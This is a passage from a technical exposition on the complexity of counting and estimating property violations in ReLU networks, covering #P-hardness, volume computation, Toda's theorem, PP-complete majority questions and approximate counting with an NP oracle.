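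The same reasoning works for longer chains, such as the formula with 20 variables and the clauses (¬x₁ ∨ x₂), (¬x₂ ∨ x₃) and so on up to (¬x₁₉ ∨ x₂₀). Its network violates the property when the inputs are in increasing order, with ties allowed, so the volume is 1/20!, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. The violation rate is much higher on a coarse grid because ties are common there.

| Evenly spaced values per input | Violation rate, running example | Violation rate of the 20-variable chain, as a multiple of its volume |
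|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4.9 × 10¹³ |
| 3 | 37.0% | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 11 | 21.5% | 109,000 |
| 101 | 17.2% | 5.9 |
| 1,001 | 16.7% | 1.21 |
| all real numbers | 16.7% | 1 |

A violation rate therefore means little unless the grid is also given. Marzari and colleagues assume a grid "without loss of generality", but their main experiments use three decimal digits, and on that grid the rate for the chain is still 21% too high. They also tested how rounding affects their estimates for one ACAS Xu property. With one decimal digit, the interval for the violation rate was 64.8 percentage points wide on average. It shrank to 2.83 points with three digits and 2.2 points with five, while the running time rose from about 213 to 315 minutes.

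For some regions there is a guarantee on how fine the grid must be. Gunluk (2026), in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes*, considers convex regions that contain the origin and that a point can't leave by lowering one of its coordinates. If such a region extends at least ℓ grid steps along every axis, the grid overestimates its volume by a factor of at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2n\sqrt{n}}{\ell}\right)^{n}.$$

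With 100 inputs, the bound guarantees an error below about 1% only if ℓ reaches about 20 million. Coarser grids may still be accurate in particular cases.

### Forcing the inputs to 0 or 1

Katz and colleagues knew that real inputs were a problem for their NP-hardness proof. They attached a further gadget to each input x, which computes

$$z = \max(0,\ \varepsilon - x) + \max(0,\ x - 1 + \varepsilon)$$

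for a small constant ε. They claimed that z lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1, and they required z to lie in this range.

Sälzer and Lange found that the claim is false. At x = 2ε, for instance, both ReLU neurons output 0, so z is 0 and the input passes. In fact every x between 0 and 1 passes, so the gadget excludes nothing. Their replacement is

$$z = \max(0,\ \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0,\ x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

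which is the distance from x to 1/2, minus 1/2. It equals 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. Requiring z = 0 for every input leaves only the corners of the cube, and the violations match the satisfying assignments again. Katz and co-workers repaired the gadget in a different way in an extended version of their paper.

The new gadget also fixes the #P-completeness proof of Marzari and colleagues for finer grids. As long as the grid contains 0 and 1, adding the gadget removes all fractional violations from the count.

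The other half of the NP-completeness proof also had a gap. Katz and colleagues used a violating input as the witness, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they didn't show that a network with a violating input always has a short one. Sälzer and Lange avoided the problem by using the list of active neurons as the witness. The journal version of their paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also supplies the missing argument. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with polynomially many digits, so a network with any violating input has one short enough to serve as the witness.

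Networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid or tanh have no such witness, because they aren't made of linear pieces. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) covers a class of networks that includes those with sigmoid or tanh activations. It shows that, for this class, the question of whether an algorithm can always decide if there is a violation is equivalent to a question about the exponential function that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski's question was still open when the paper was written.

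### Violations that take up no volume

With the repaired gadget, the running example has exactly four violations in the whole cube. Each is an isolated point, so their total volume is 0. A complete verifier would correctly report a violation even though the violation rate is 0. Counting the violating points of these networks is as hard as #SAT. Their volume is 0 whether or not the formula is satisfiable, so it can't be used to learn anything about the formula.

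This can only happen if the violation condition includes a boundary case, such as "the output is exactly n" or "the output is at least n". Suppose instead that a violation is an output strictly below 0. A ReLU network is continuous, so if its output is below 0 at one point, it is also below 0 at all nearby points. Every violation in the cube then belongs to a region with positive volume, though it may be extremely small.

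The allowed set can also have no volume. For example, the repaired reduction for binarized networks requires all copies of a variable to be equal. With real inputs, this makes the allowed set a slice of the cube with zero volume, so dividing the volume of the violating inputs by the volume of the allowed set gives 0/0. The rate is still meaningful if we measure both sets within the slice, as we would measure areas on a sheet of paper.

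### Turning the count into a volume

To show that computing the volume is hard, we need a network in which every satisfying assignment contributes the same known volume. We can get one by replacing the sum in each clause with a maximum. A literal still has the value x or 1 − x, but a clause now has the value of its largest literal. ReLU networks can compute this because max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). The output is

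$$p = \sum_{\text{clauses}} \max\left(0,\ \tfrac12 - \text{value of the clause}\right),$$

and we call an input a violation if p = 0.

Now cut the cube in half along every axis, which gives 2ⁿ smaller cubes for n variables, one at each corner. Inside a small cube, a literal is above 1/2 exactly if it is true at that corner. If the corner satisfies the formula, every clause has a value above 1/2, so p is 0 throughout the small cube. Otherwise, some clause has only false literals, and p is positive throughout the interior. The faces between the small cubes have no volume, so we can ignore them. A formula with k satisfying assignments therefore gives

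$$\text{violation volume} = \frac{k}{2^n}.$$

In the running example, the violation volume is 4/8, the same as the violation rate on the 0/1 grid. A program that computes exact violation volumes could solve #SAT by multiplying the volume by 2ⁿ. Multiplying an estimate that is within 1% of the volume likewise gives the count within 1%, so approximating the volume is at least as hard as approximating the count.

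*Approximating the Volume of Tropical Polytopes is Difficult* (2017) uses the same idea for regions described with maxima, minima and sums. In its example, a formula with three solutions becomes a square with one quarter missing, so three quarters of the area remain.

Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2025), in *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard*, use smaller boxes, with sides of length η < 1/2. Their network outputs 1 on a box at each satisfying corner, and 0 on the entire cube if the formula is unsatisfiable, so its average output is either 0 or at least ηⁿ. Assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, they use this gap to show that no algorithm can estimate the average output of every ReLU network at a better rate than random sampling, even with full access to the weights. The hypothesis is that brute-force search is essentially the best way to solve SAT with long clauses.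 Random sampling needs about four times as many samples to halve its error.

Bournez and colleagues use networks with a single input, a number whose digits encode an assignment. The network outputs the number of clauses that the assignment leaves false.

### Why volume is #P-hard but not #P-complete

A #P function counts something, so its values are whole numbers. A volume can be a fraction such as 1/6, so computing it exactly can't be #P-complete. The problem can still be #P-hard. *Minimal witnesses for probabilistic timed automata* (2020) notes that the usual definition of #P-hardness allows Turing reductions, and these may multiply a volume by 2ⁿ.

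In the other direction, #P functions are enough to compute volumes to many digits. The number of violations on a grid is a #P function even if the step size has polynomially many digits, so the grid can be fine enough that the cells on the region's boundary don't affect the digits we want. For polytopes, the survey *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* lists volume as both #P-hard and "#P-easy", and credits both results to Dyer and Frieze.

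Even deciding which of two volumes is larger can be PP-hard. *Minimal witnesses for probabilistic timed automata* proves this for two parts of a system with clocks, and the small cubes give the same result for neural networks. We can compare the network for a formula with a second network that violates its property on exactly half the cube, where x₁ is at least 1/2. The first network's violation volume is at least as large as the second's exactly when at least half of all assignments satisfy the formula, and deciding this is PP-hard. Choosing the safer of two networks by their exact violation volumes is therefore PP-hard in the worst case.

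### One cut through the cube

The volume of the violating set can be hard to compute even if the set is a single convex piece. As Gunluk recounts, Dyer and Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the volume of a polytope is #P-hard, even if the polytope is the part of the unit cube on one side of a flat cut. A single neuron makes such a cut by separating the inputs whose weighted sum is at most a threshold b from the rest.

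We can derive this from #SubsetSum, the problem behind the hardness of counting for a threshold neuron. Let the weights w₁, ..., wₙ be positive whole numbers. Without the upper limit of 1 on the inputs, the region below the cut is a corner-shaped piece with volume bⁿ/(n! w₁⋯wₙ). We then have to subtract the part where x₁ is above 1, which is a smaller corner of the same shape with b − w₁ in place of b, and likewise for the other inputs. This removes the overlaps too often, so we add them back, and so on. The result is

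$$V(b) = \frac{1}{n!\,w_1\cdots w_n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S|}\max\bigl(0,\ b-w(S)\bigr)^n,$$

where S runs over all subsets of the weights, |S| is the size of the subset and w(S) is its sum. For x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3/2, for example, the formula gives ½(9/4 − 1/4 − 1/4) = 7/8.

The sum involves 2ⁿ subsets, but we can learn about them from a few volumes. Let b vary between whole numbers k and k + 1. Only subsets with a sum of at most k contribute, so V(b) is a polynomial of degree at most n in this range, and n + 1 volumes determine it. Apart from the known factor in front, its coefficient of bⁿ is the number of these subsets with an even size minus the number with an odd size. If we subtract the corresponding difference for b between k − 1 and k, we get the difference for subsets whose sum is exactly k.

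The signs can still cancel. The weights 1, 2 and 3 have two subsets with sum 3, {3} and {1, 2}, but one has odd size and the other even, so the result is 0. To prevent this, we give every weight a partner and add a new digit position for each pair, in front of all the existing digits. Both members of the pair have a 1 in that position, and the partner has zeros everywhere else. The target sum has a 1 in each new position, so a subset that reaches it must contain exactly one member of every pair. These subsets all have the same size and therefore the same sign, so the result is the answer to #SubsetSum, up to a known sign.

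So computing the exact violation volume is #P-hard even for a single neuron. Because this proof uses subtraction, as the counting proof does, it doesn't rule out good estimates.

### Adding up the linear pieces

One could compute the violation volume of a larger network piece by piece, where each piece consists of the inputs with the same activation pattern. If the conditions on the output are linear, the violations within each piece form a polytope, and the total volume is the sum of the volumes of these polytopes. In the running example, the planes x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₃ divide the cube into four pieces, and the violations are the inputs in the piece where both hidden neurons output 0.

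The number of terms in this sum depends on how we define a piece. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a linear region in the literature. Some are based on which neurons are active, while others are based only on the function the network computes, so neighbouring pieces with the same linear function can merge. One of their example networks, with two inputs and six hidden neurons, has between three and seven regions depending on the definition.

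For networks with one hidden layer, counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions. The proof starts from the problem of counting the cells into which a set of planes through the origin divides space, which was already known to be #P-complete. Each plane becomes a ReLU neuron that switches on at the plane, and the network adds up the neurons' outputs. The network computes a different linear function on each cell, so the number of regions equals the number of cells.

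With more layers, even a rough estimate becomes hard for the four definitions that depend only on the function. Stargalla and colleagues turn a formula with n variables into a network with three hidden layers. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network computes the constant function 0 and has one region; otherwise, it has at least 2ⁿ + 1 regions. Telling the two cases apart solves SAT, so approximating the number of regions within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 is NP-hard. For n = 100, this factor is about 10³⁰. For the two definitions based on active neurons, which are the most natural ones for adding up volumes, the paper proves only that exact counting is hard.

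The number of pieces and the volume of each piece are separate sources of difficulty. A single neuron divides the cube into at most two pieces, but computing the volume of one of them is #P-hard. In the network with the small cubes, each cube has volume 1/2ⁿ, and the hard part is counting the cubes that contain violations.

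## How far above NP does exact counting lie?

Exact counting is at least as hard as deciding whether a violation exists. Toda's theorem, published in 1991, is a much stronger result. It implies that an exact counter, used as a subroutine, would let us solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time (PH ⊆ P^#P). This was surprising because counting has no obvious connection to the alternating "there exists" and "for all" quantifiers that define the hierarchy.

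It is easy to show that if exact counting took polynomial time, then P would equal NP and the hierarchy would collapse to P. Toda's theorem is stronger because it applies to a counter of any speed, while this argument requires a polynomial-time one. For example, Arora and Barak note that a subexponential algorithm for #SAT, one running in time 2 to the power n^o(1), would yield subexponential algorithms for the entire hierarchy. Nobody knows whether a subexponential algorithm for SAT would do the same.

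*A Simple Proof of Toda's Theorem* (Fortnow, 2009) divides the proof into two halves. The first uses random choices to turn a question with quantifiers into one about whether some number of solutions is odd. The second finds the answer with a single exact count.

### From existence to parity

Deciding whether the number of solutions is odd is a parity question, and these questions form the class ⊕P, pronounced "parity P". Parity alone doesn't show whether a solution exists. The running example, (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃), has four satisfying assignments and an unsatisfiable formula has none, so both counts are even.

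Valiant and Vazirani solved this problem by adding random conditions until, with luck, exactly one solution is left. For each condition, we pick a random subset of the variables and toss a coin to decide whether an even or an odd number of them must be true. Each condition removes about half of all assignments. The satisfying assignments of the running example are (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). If we happen to require that an odd number of x₁ and x₃ be true, only (0, 1, 1) remains, so the count is odd.

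Suppose the set S of solutions has between 2^(k−2) and 2^(k−1) members, and we add k conditions. Each solution survives with probability p = 2^(−k), and any two survive together with probability p². The expected number of survivors, |S|p, is therefore between 1/4 and 1/2. The chance of at least one survivor is at least |S|p minus p² for every pair of solutions, and the chance of two or more is at most p² for every pair. There are fewer than |S|²/2 pairs, so

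$$\Pr[\text{exactly one survivor}] \ \ge\ |S|p - |S|^2p^2 \ \ge\ \tfrac{3}{16}.$$

Arora and Barak round this down to 1/8. In the running example with k = 3, the actual probability is about 33%.

We don't know the size of S, so we choose k at random from the n values 2, ..., n + 1, where n is the number of variables. The choice is right with probability at least 1/n, so the overall chance of isolating one solution is at least 1/(8n). If the formula has no solutions, the number of surviving solutions is always 0, which is even. For a satisfiable formula with 100 variables, the chance that 5,600 independent attempts all fail to isolate a solution is below one in a thousand.

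These attempts don't need separate parity questions, because we can do arithmetic with counts. If we join two formulas on separate variables with AND, their counts multiply. If an extra variable selects which of the two has to hold (and fixes the variables of the other), their counts add up. For two formulas with counts a and b, we can therefore build one with the count

$$(a+1)(b+1)+1,$$

which is odd exactly when a or b is odd. Adding 1 to a count flips its parity, which acts as "not".

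### Removing the quantifiers

One question from the second level of the hierarchy is whether there is an x such that φ(x, w) is true for all w. For a fixed x, we can use random conditions on w to test whether any w makes φ(x, w) false. Combining the attempts and flipping the parity gives a count c(x) that is odd if φ(x, w) is true for all w and even otherwise, apart from a small chance of error.

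We still have to determine whether any x has an odd c(x). We put random conditions on x as well, and add up c(x) over the values of x that satisfy them. Even terms don't affect the parity of a sum, so the total is odd exactly when an odd number of these x have an odd c(x). The total is the number of solutions of one larger formula, so we have reduced both quantifiers to a single parity question.

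The random conditions on w have to work for all values of x at once. If x has 100 bits, the error for each value must be well below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With w also 100 bits long, about 59,000 attempts keep the total error from this step below 1%. The number of attempts grows roughly as n² if x and w each have n bits. (The 2007 draft of Arora and Barak's textbook prints a number that grows only as n log n, which is too small.)

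Fortnow's proof is so short because it uses three older theorems for these steps. The theorem of Valiant and Vazirani implies that a coin-tossing algorithm with a parity oracle can answer every NP question. Papadimitriou and Zachos showed that a parity question about parity questions can be rewritten as a single parity question, as with the sum of the c(x). Zachos proved that if coin-tossing algorithms can answer all NP questions, they can answer all questions in the hierarchy. All three theorems remain true if every algorithm in them is given the same extra oracle.

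Fortnow gives every algorithm a parity oracle. The first theorem then places NP inside BPP with a nested parity oracle, and the second removes the nesting:

$$\mathrm{NP}^{\oplus\mathrm{P}} \subseteq \mathrm{BPP}^{\oplus\mathrm{P}^{\oplus\mathrm{P}}} = \mathrm{BPP}^{\oplus\mathrm{P}}.$$

So when all algorithms have a parity oracle, randomized polynomial time contains NP, and by the third theorem it also contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. This gives PH ⊆ BPP^⊕P, the first half of Toda's theorem.

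### Reading the answer from one count

The algorithm from the first half tosses m coins and produces a formula for each outcome. If the answer to the original question is yes, at least 2/3 of the 2ᵐ formulas have an odd count, and if it is no, at most 1/3 do. We can therefore answer the question by finding how many of the counts are odd.

The sum of the counts doesn't tell us. For example, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 are both 8, but the first sum has two odd terms and the second has none. Toda's solution is to replace each count c by

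$$p(c) = 4c^3 + 3c^4.$$

If c is a multiple of N, then p(c) is a multiple of N². If c is one less than a multiple of N, then p(c) is one less than a multiple of N². In the second case, c = aN − 1 for some integer a. Up to multiples of N², 4c³ is 12aN − 4 and 3c⁴ is 3 − 12aN, and these add up to −1.

With N = 2, every even count becomes a multiple of 4, and every odd count becomes one less than a multiple of 4. Each odd count therefore lowers the sum by 1 modulo 4. The table shows this for one coin toss, which gives two counts.

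| Counts | Their sum | Sum of the p(c) | Remainder after division by 4 | Odd counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 8 | 80 + 4,752 = 4,832 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 5 | 7 | 80 + 2,375 = 2,455 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 351 + 2,375 = 2,726 | 2 | 2 |

More coin tosses need a larger modulus, since there can be up to 2ᵐ odd counts. Each further application of p squares the modulus, from 4 to 16 to 256 and so on. Seven rounds reach 2¹²⁸, which is enough for 100 coins. Each round lengthens the formulas by a constant factor, so their length stays polynomial in m.

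Because p contains only sums and products, p(c) is again the number of solutions of some formula. Treating the coin tosses as variables combines all 2ᵐ formulas into one, whose number of solutions is the sum of all the p(c). We can therefore answer the original question with one call to the exact counter and one division with remainder. Fortnow instead uses 3c² − 2c³, which has a lower degree, but because of the minus sign the proof has to work with differences of counts.

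The answer is in the last m + 1 binary digits of the count, so an estimate within 1% would be useless here. Estimates are much easier to get. Trevisan points out that approximate counting lies within the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, by a theorem that goes back to Stockmeyer. If exact counting were also on some fixed level, the whole hierarchy would collapse to at most one level higher, by Toda's theorem.

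### What an exact counter could answer about a network

Counting violations on 0/1 inputs is #P-complete, so a program that does this exactly could serve as the counting oracle in Toda's theorem. It could then be used to solve many problems that don't involve counting.

One such question is whether some k features of an input guarantee its classification, whatever values the other features take. Barceló and colleagues placed this question on the second level of the hierarchy. We could answer it by using Toda's method to turn it into one large formula, building a network with as many violations as the formula has satisfying assignments, and counting those violations once. Backdoor detection, another second-level question, also needs only one exact count.

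Wurm uses a 1985 theorem by Sontag to place other questions about ReLU networks in the polynomial hierarchy. The result covers questions that quantify only over inputs, including real-valued ones, and put linear conditions on the values in the network. The number of alternating quantifiers gives a level of the hierarchy that contains the question. An exact counter for 0/1 inputs could therefore answer these questions about real-valued inputs, as long as the number of alternations is fixed.

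The conditions are no longer linear when we ask whether small errors in the stored weights could make a network unsafe, because the unknown weights multiply the unknown values of the neurons. Wurm proves that verification with uncertain weights is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This is true even if every neuron computes the identity function, although such a network is easy to verify when its weights are known. Nobody has shown that ∃ℝ lies inside the polynomial hierarchy, so Toda's theorem doesn't apply.

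Toda's theorem compares the difficulty of problems without giving a running time for any of them, so it doesn't prove that exact counting takes exponential time. Nobody has ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm for exact counting. If one exists, the theorem implies that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy can also be solved in polynomial time.

The reverse may not hold. If P = NP, every #P function would have an FPTAS, as Arora and Barak note, but exact counting might still be hard. The stronger assumption P = PSPACE would make exact counting possible in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and a program can count violations within that limit by trying the inputs one after another.

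### Is the violation rate at least one half?

A safety standard might depend only on whether the violation rate exceeds some limit, not on the exact count. In the 1970s, Gill and Simon proved that deciding whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a CNF formula is PP-complete. The ReLU network built from a formula takes the formula's variables as its inputs, so its violation rate equals the share of satisfying assignments. Deciding whether a network's violation rate is at least 50% is therefore PP-complete.

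Lowering the limit on the violation rate doesn't make the question easier. We can add 19 input bits to a network and count an input as a violation only if the original bits violate the property and the new bits are all 0. This divides the violation rate by 2¹⁹. The old rate is at least 1/2 exactly when the new one is at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

A program that answers such questions could also find the exact count, with the extra input bit described earlier. Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, write the construction as a formula. Let F have n variables, and let G be a formula on the same variables with exactly t satisfying assignments. With a new variable y, the formula

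$$H = (y \vee F) \wedge (\neg y \vee G)$$

has t more satisfying assignments than F. To test whether F has at least s of them, we set t to 2ⁿ − s and ask the majority question about H.

In the running example, n is 3 and the count is 4. To test whether the count is at least 4, we set t to 4. H then has 8 satisfying assignments out of 16, so the answer is yes. For "at least 6", t is 2 and H has only 6, so the answer is no. For "at least 5", t is 3 and H has 7, so the answer is again no, and the count must be 4.

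It is easy to build G into a network. Weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on turn the input bits into a whole number v, and

$$\max(0,\ t-v) - \max(0,\ t-v-1)$$

is 1 if v is less than t and 0 otherwise. This happens for exactly t inputs.

In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied whether some set of at most k features can be fixed so that the decision stays the same with probability at least δ when the other features are random. This is a threshold version of the question about features that guarantee a classification. Their classifiers are Boolean circuits, which ReLU networks can reproduce exactly. For example, the function (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ ¬x₃ outputs 1 on the input (1, 1, 1). Fixing x₁ at 1 keeps that output for three of the four settings of x₂ and x₃, so one feature is enough for δ = 75%. Guaranteeing the output requires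 fixing two features, x₁ and x₂.

The weaker requirement appears to be the harder one to check. One counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee, while a probability depends on how many counterexamples there are. The table combines the results of Barceló and colleagues for guarantees with those of Wäldchen and colleagues for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1.

| Requirement | Check a given set of features | Is there a set of at most k features? |
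|---|---|---|
| The decision never changes | coNP-complete | complete for the second level |
| The decision stays the same with probability at least δ | PP-hard | NP^PP-complete |

NP^PP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short witness that a polynomial-time algorithm can check with a PP oracle. By Toda's theorem, NP^PP contains the whole polynomial hierarchy.

Wäldchen and colleagues attribute the PP part of the difficulty to cases in which the probability is extremely close to δ. If the probability is guaranteed to be either at least δ or at most δ − γ, for some fixed gap γ, random sampling can check a given set. Even then, finding a small set remains hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest set within a factor of d^0.9, where d is the number of features.

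### Formulas with short clauses

#3SAT is #P-complete, so it seems natural that the majority question for 3-CNF formulas, whose clauses have at most three literals, should be PP-complete. Several papers claimed that it was. Akmal and Williams proved that it is in P. For every fixed clause length k and every fixed fraction ρ, a linear-time algorithm can decide whether at least a fraction ρ of all assignments satisfy a formula.

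This doesn't contradict the #P-completeness of #3SAT, because the reduction to 3-CNF formulas preserves the number of solutions but adds variables, which lowers the solutions' share of all assignments. The clause (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) is true for 15 of 16 assignments, or 94%. Its corrected translation into short clauses also has 15 solutions, but the extra variable w raises the number of assignments to 32. The share falls to 47%, so the answer to the majority question changes from yes to no.

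Translating a circuit with m gates into a 3-CNF formula adds m variables and divides the share of satisfying assignments by 2ᵐ. To answer the majority question for the circuit, we would compare the formula's share with 2^(−m−1), a threshold that shrinks as the circuit grows. Questions with such thresholds remain hard. For example, Bailey, Dalmau and Kolaitis showed that deciding whether a 3-CNF formula with n variables has more than 2^(n/3) solutions is PP-complete. With 300 variables, the threshold is 2¹⁰⁰ out of 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments.

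The binary search fails for a related reason. It needs a formula G with exactly t solutions, but a clause with three literals excludes 1/8 of all assignments, so no 3-CNF formula is satisfied by a fraction of assignments strictly between 7/8 and 1. For many values of t, there is therefore no suitable G.

The algorithm is easiest to follow for clauses with two literals. It repeatedly picks a clause that shares no variables with those already picked. Each picked clause is true for 3/4 of the assignments, independently of the others, so if it finds three, at most 27/64 of the assignments (about 42%) satisfy the formula, and the answer is no. If it finds only one or two, they contain at most four variables, and every other clause contains at least one of these. The algorithm tries all settings of these variables that satisfy the picked clauses. The remaining clauses then have at most one literal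 each, which makes the exact count easy.

If a formula with three literals per clause contains six clauses that share no variables, at most (7/8)⁶, or about 45%, of assignments satisfy it, so the answer to whether at least half do is no. If it contains no such six, setting the variables in a largest set of clauses that share none leaves clauses with at most two literals, but counting the solutions of such formulas is still #P-complete.

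Akmal and Williams avoid this count when they can decide the answer without it. If some literal occurs in every clause, making that literal true satisfies the whole formula, so the answer is yes, even though the exact count may be very hard to compute.

Now suppose no literal occurs in every clause, but some literal occurs in eight clauses that share no other variables. When this literal is false, at most (3/4)⁸, or about 10%, of the assignments satisfy these clauses. When it is true, some clause without it still excludes at least 1/8 of the assignments, so at most 87.5% satisfy the formula. The average is below 49%, so the answer is no. If none of these cases applies, the formula is constrained enough that the algorithm can count its solutions exactly by trying a bounded number of settings.

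The running time is linear in the length of the formula, but the constant factor in the proof is above 10¹¹⁸ and grows extremely quickly as ρ gets smaller. Akmal and Williams note that they didn't try to make the constant small.

*On the Satisfaction Probability of k-CNF Formulas* (2022) explains the result through gaps like the one between 7/8 and 1. For any fixed clause length and threshold, there is an interval just below the threshold in which no formula's share of satisfying assignments can fall. A sufficiently accurate additive estimate of the share is therefore enough to decide whether it reaches the threshold.

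For formulas with short clauses, the last digits of the count are thus the hard ones to compute. Akmal and Williams showed how to compute any fixed number of leading binary digits in linear time. The last binary digit is the parity of the count, and Valiant showed that computing it is ⊕P-complete even when clauses have only two literals. Toda's proof relies on these last digits.

Small changes to the majority question make it hard again. For formulas whose clauses have at most four literals, it is easy to decide whether at least half of all assignments satisfy the formula, but NP-complete to decide whether more than half do. The hardness proof adds the same new variable to every clause of a 3-CNF formula. Every assignment that makes this variable true satisfies the new formula, and these are exactly half of all assignments. The total therefore exceeds half exactly when the original formula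 has a solution.

A single long clause has an even greater effect. Let F be a 3-CNF formula with clauses C₁, ..., Cₘ, and add new variables x and y₁, ..., yₜ to form

$$(x \vee C_1) \wedge \dots \wedge (x \vee C_m) \wedge (\neg x \vee y_1 \vee \dots \vee y_t).$$

When x is false, F has to hold. When x is true, at least one of the yᵢ has to be true, which excludes a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of the cases. If a fraction q of all assignments satisfy F, the share for the new formula is therefore

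$$\tfrac12\,q + \tfrac12\left(1-2^{-t}\right) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(q-2^{-t}\right).$$

This is at least 1/2 exactly when q is at least 2⁻ᵗ. The long clause therefore turns a question about the threshold 2⁻ᵗ into one about the threshold 1/2, and Akmal and Williams use it to show that the majority question is again PP-complete.

A ReLU network can represent a clause with one hidden neuron, whether the clause has three literals or 100. The easy case therefore doesn't apply to networks unless something else keeps their clauses short. The majority question remains PP-complete even for the networks of Bournez and colleagues, which have only three neurons per hidden layer, so narrow layers alone don't make it easy.

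## How well can violations be estimated with an NP oracle?

An NP oracle makes it easy to estimate the number of violations well, though probably not to count them exactly. Stockmeyer proved in *The Complexity of Approximate Counting* (1983; journal version 1985) that, with an NP oracle, every #P function has an FPRAS, which estimates it within any chosen factor 1 + ε. If a complete verifier answered instantly, we could therefore estimate a network's number of violations within 10%, even if only one input in 10¹⁸ is a violation.

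The method randomly shrinks the set of violations until only a few are left, then scales their number back up. Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, traces the underlying ideas to work by Michael Sipser.

### Halving the violations

For a network with n input bits, the random parity conditions from the proof of Toda's theorem can shrink the set of violations. Each condition requires an even or an odd number of 1s in a random subset of the input bits, which removes about half of the violations. The proof adds conditions until a single solution is likely to remain, but an estimate should stop at a few dozen, because a count that size varies proportionally much less from one random choice of conditions to the next.

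Trevisan (2010), in *Counting Problems*, gives a version with explicit constants. Given m random conditions, we ask the oracle whether at least 48 violations satisfy all of them. This is an NP question because a list of 48 different violations is a witness that we can check by running the network 48 times. We ask it for m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with new random conditions each time, until the answer is no. If m is the last value for which the answer was yes, the estimate is 64 · 2ᵐ. If the answer is no for m = 0, there are fewer than 48 violations, and we can find their exact number by asking whether there is at least one, at least two and so on.

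Let S be the set of violations, and |S| their number. The answers are reliable outside a narrow range:

- If |S| is at least 2^(m+6), the answer is yes with probability at least 3/4.
- If |S| is at most 2^(m+5), the answer is no with probability at least 7/8.

Suppose no answer is wrong in this sense. If the last yes comes with m conditions, then |S| is above 2^(m+5), and since the answer with m + 1 conditions is no, |S| is below 2^(m+7). The estimate 2^(m+6) is therefore within a factor of 2 of |S|.

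### Why the number of survivors is predictable

A given input satisfies a random condition with probability 1/2, because a coin toss decides between even and odd. Take two different inputs and a bit in which they differ. Whether they have the same parity on the random subset depends on whether the subset includes this bit, which happens with probability 1/2. Both inputs satisfy the condition if they have the same parity and the coin toss picks that parity, which happens with probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, just as if each input satisfied it independently. With m conditions, each input satisfies all of them with probability p = 2⁻ᵐ, and any two inputs both do so with probability p². This property is called pairwise independence.

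Let X be the number of surviving violations. Its expected value is μ = |S|/2ᵐ. Under pairwise independence, the variance of X is the sum of the variances for the individual violations. Each of these is p(1 − p), so the total is at most μ. Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large deviation in terms of the variance, then gives

$$\Pr\bigl[\,|X-\mu| \ge t\,\bigr] \ \le\ \frac{\mu}{t^2}.$$

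If |S| is at least 2^(m+6), then μ is at least 64, so X can be below 48 only if it falls short of μ by at least μ/4. The probability of this is at most 16/μ, which is at most 1/4. If |S| is at most 2^(m+5), then μ is at most 32, so X can reach 48 only if it exceeds μ by at least 16. The probability of this is at most 32/16² = 1/8.

Larger groups of violations don't survive independently. For example, if three inputs satisfy all the conditions, so does their bitwise sum modulo 2. We therefore can't use the much stronger bounds that hold for fully independent events, but we can still make errors rare by repetition. If we ask each question 50 times with new conditions and take the majority answer, the error probability falls below 1/400. A network with 100 input bits needs fewer than 100 values of m, so all the majority answers are reliable with probability above 3/4.

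### An example with 2⁴⁰ violations

Suppose a network has 100 input bits and 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) violations. The violation rate is 2⁻⁶⁰, so we would have to run the network on about 10¹⁸ random inputs, on average, to find one violation. The table shows what happens with parity conditions. Its last column is the bound from Chebyshev's inequality.

| Parity conditions | Expected survivors | Likely answer to "at least 48?" | Chance of the opposite answer |
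|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | yes | at most 0.1% |
| 33 | 128 | yes | at most 2% |
| 34 | 64 | yes | at most 25% |
| 35 | 32 | no | at most 12.5% |
| 36 | 16 | no | at most 1.6% |
| 40 | 1 | no | at most 0.05% |

The last yes most likely comes with 34 conditions, which gives the estimate 2^(34+6) = 2⁴⁰, and this happens to be exactly right. If there were 2⁴⁰ + 2³⁹ violations instead, on average 96 would survive 34 conditions and 48 would survive 35, so the answer for 35 conditions could easily be yes or no. The estimate would then be 2⁴⁰ or 2⁴¹, both within a factor of 2 of the true count.

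These numbers don't depend on the size of the input space. If the network had 1,000 input bits and still 2⁴⁰ violations, the answer would change at the same place, even though the violation rate would be 2⁻⁹⁶⁰.

### From a factor of 2 to 10%

To improve the estimate, we can run the same algorithm on several copies of the network. Take q copies with separate inputs, and call the combined input a violation if every copy violates the property. The combined network has |S|^q violations, because we can choose a violation for each copy freely. If we know this number within a factor of 2 and take the q-th root, we know |S| within a factor of

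$$2^{1/q}.$$

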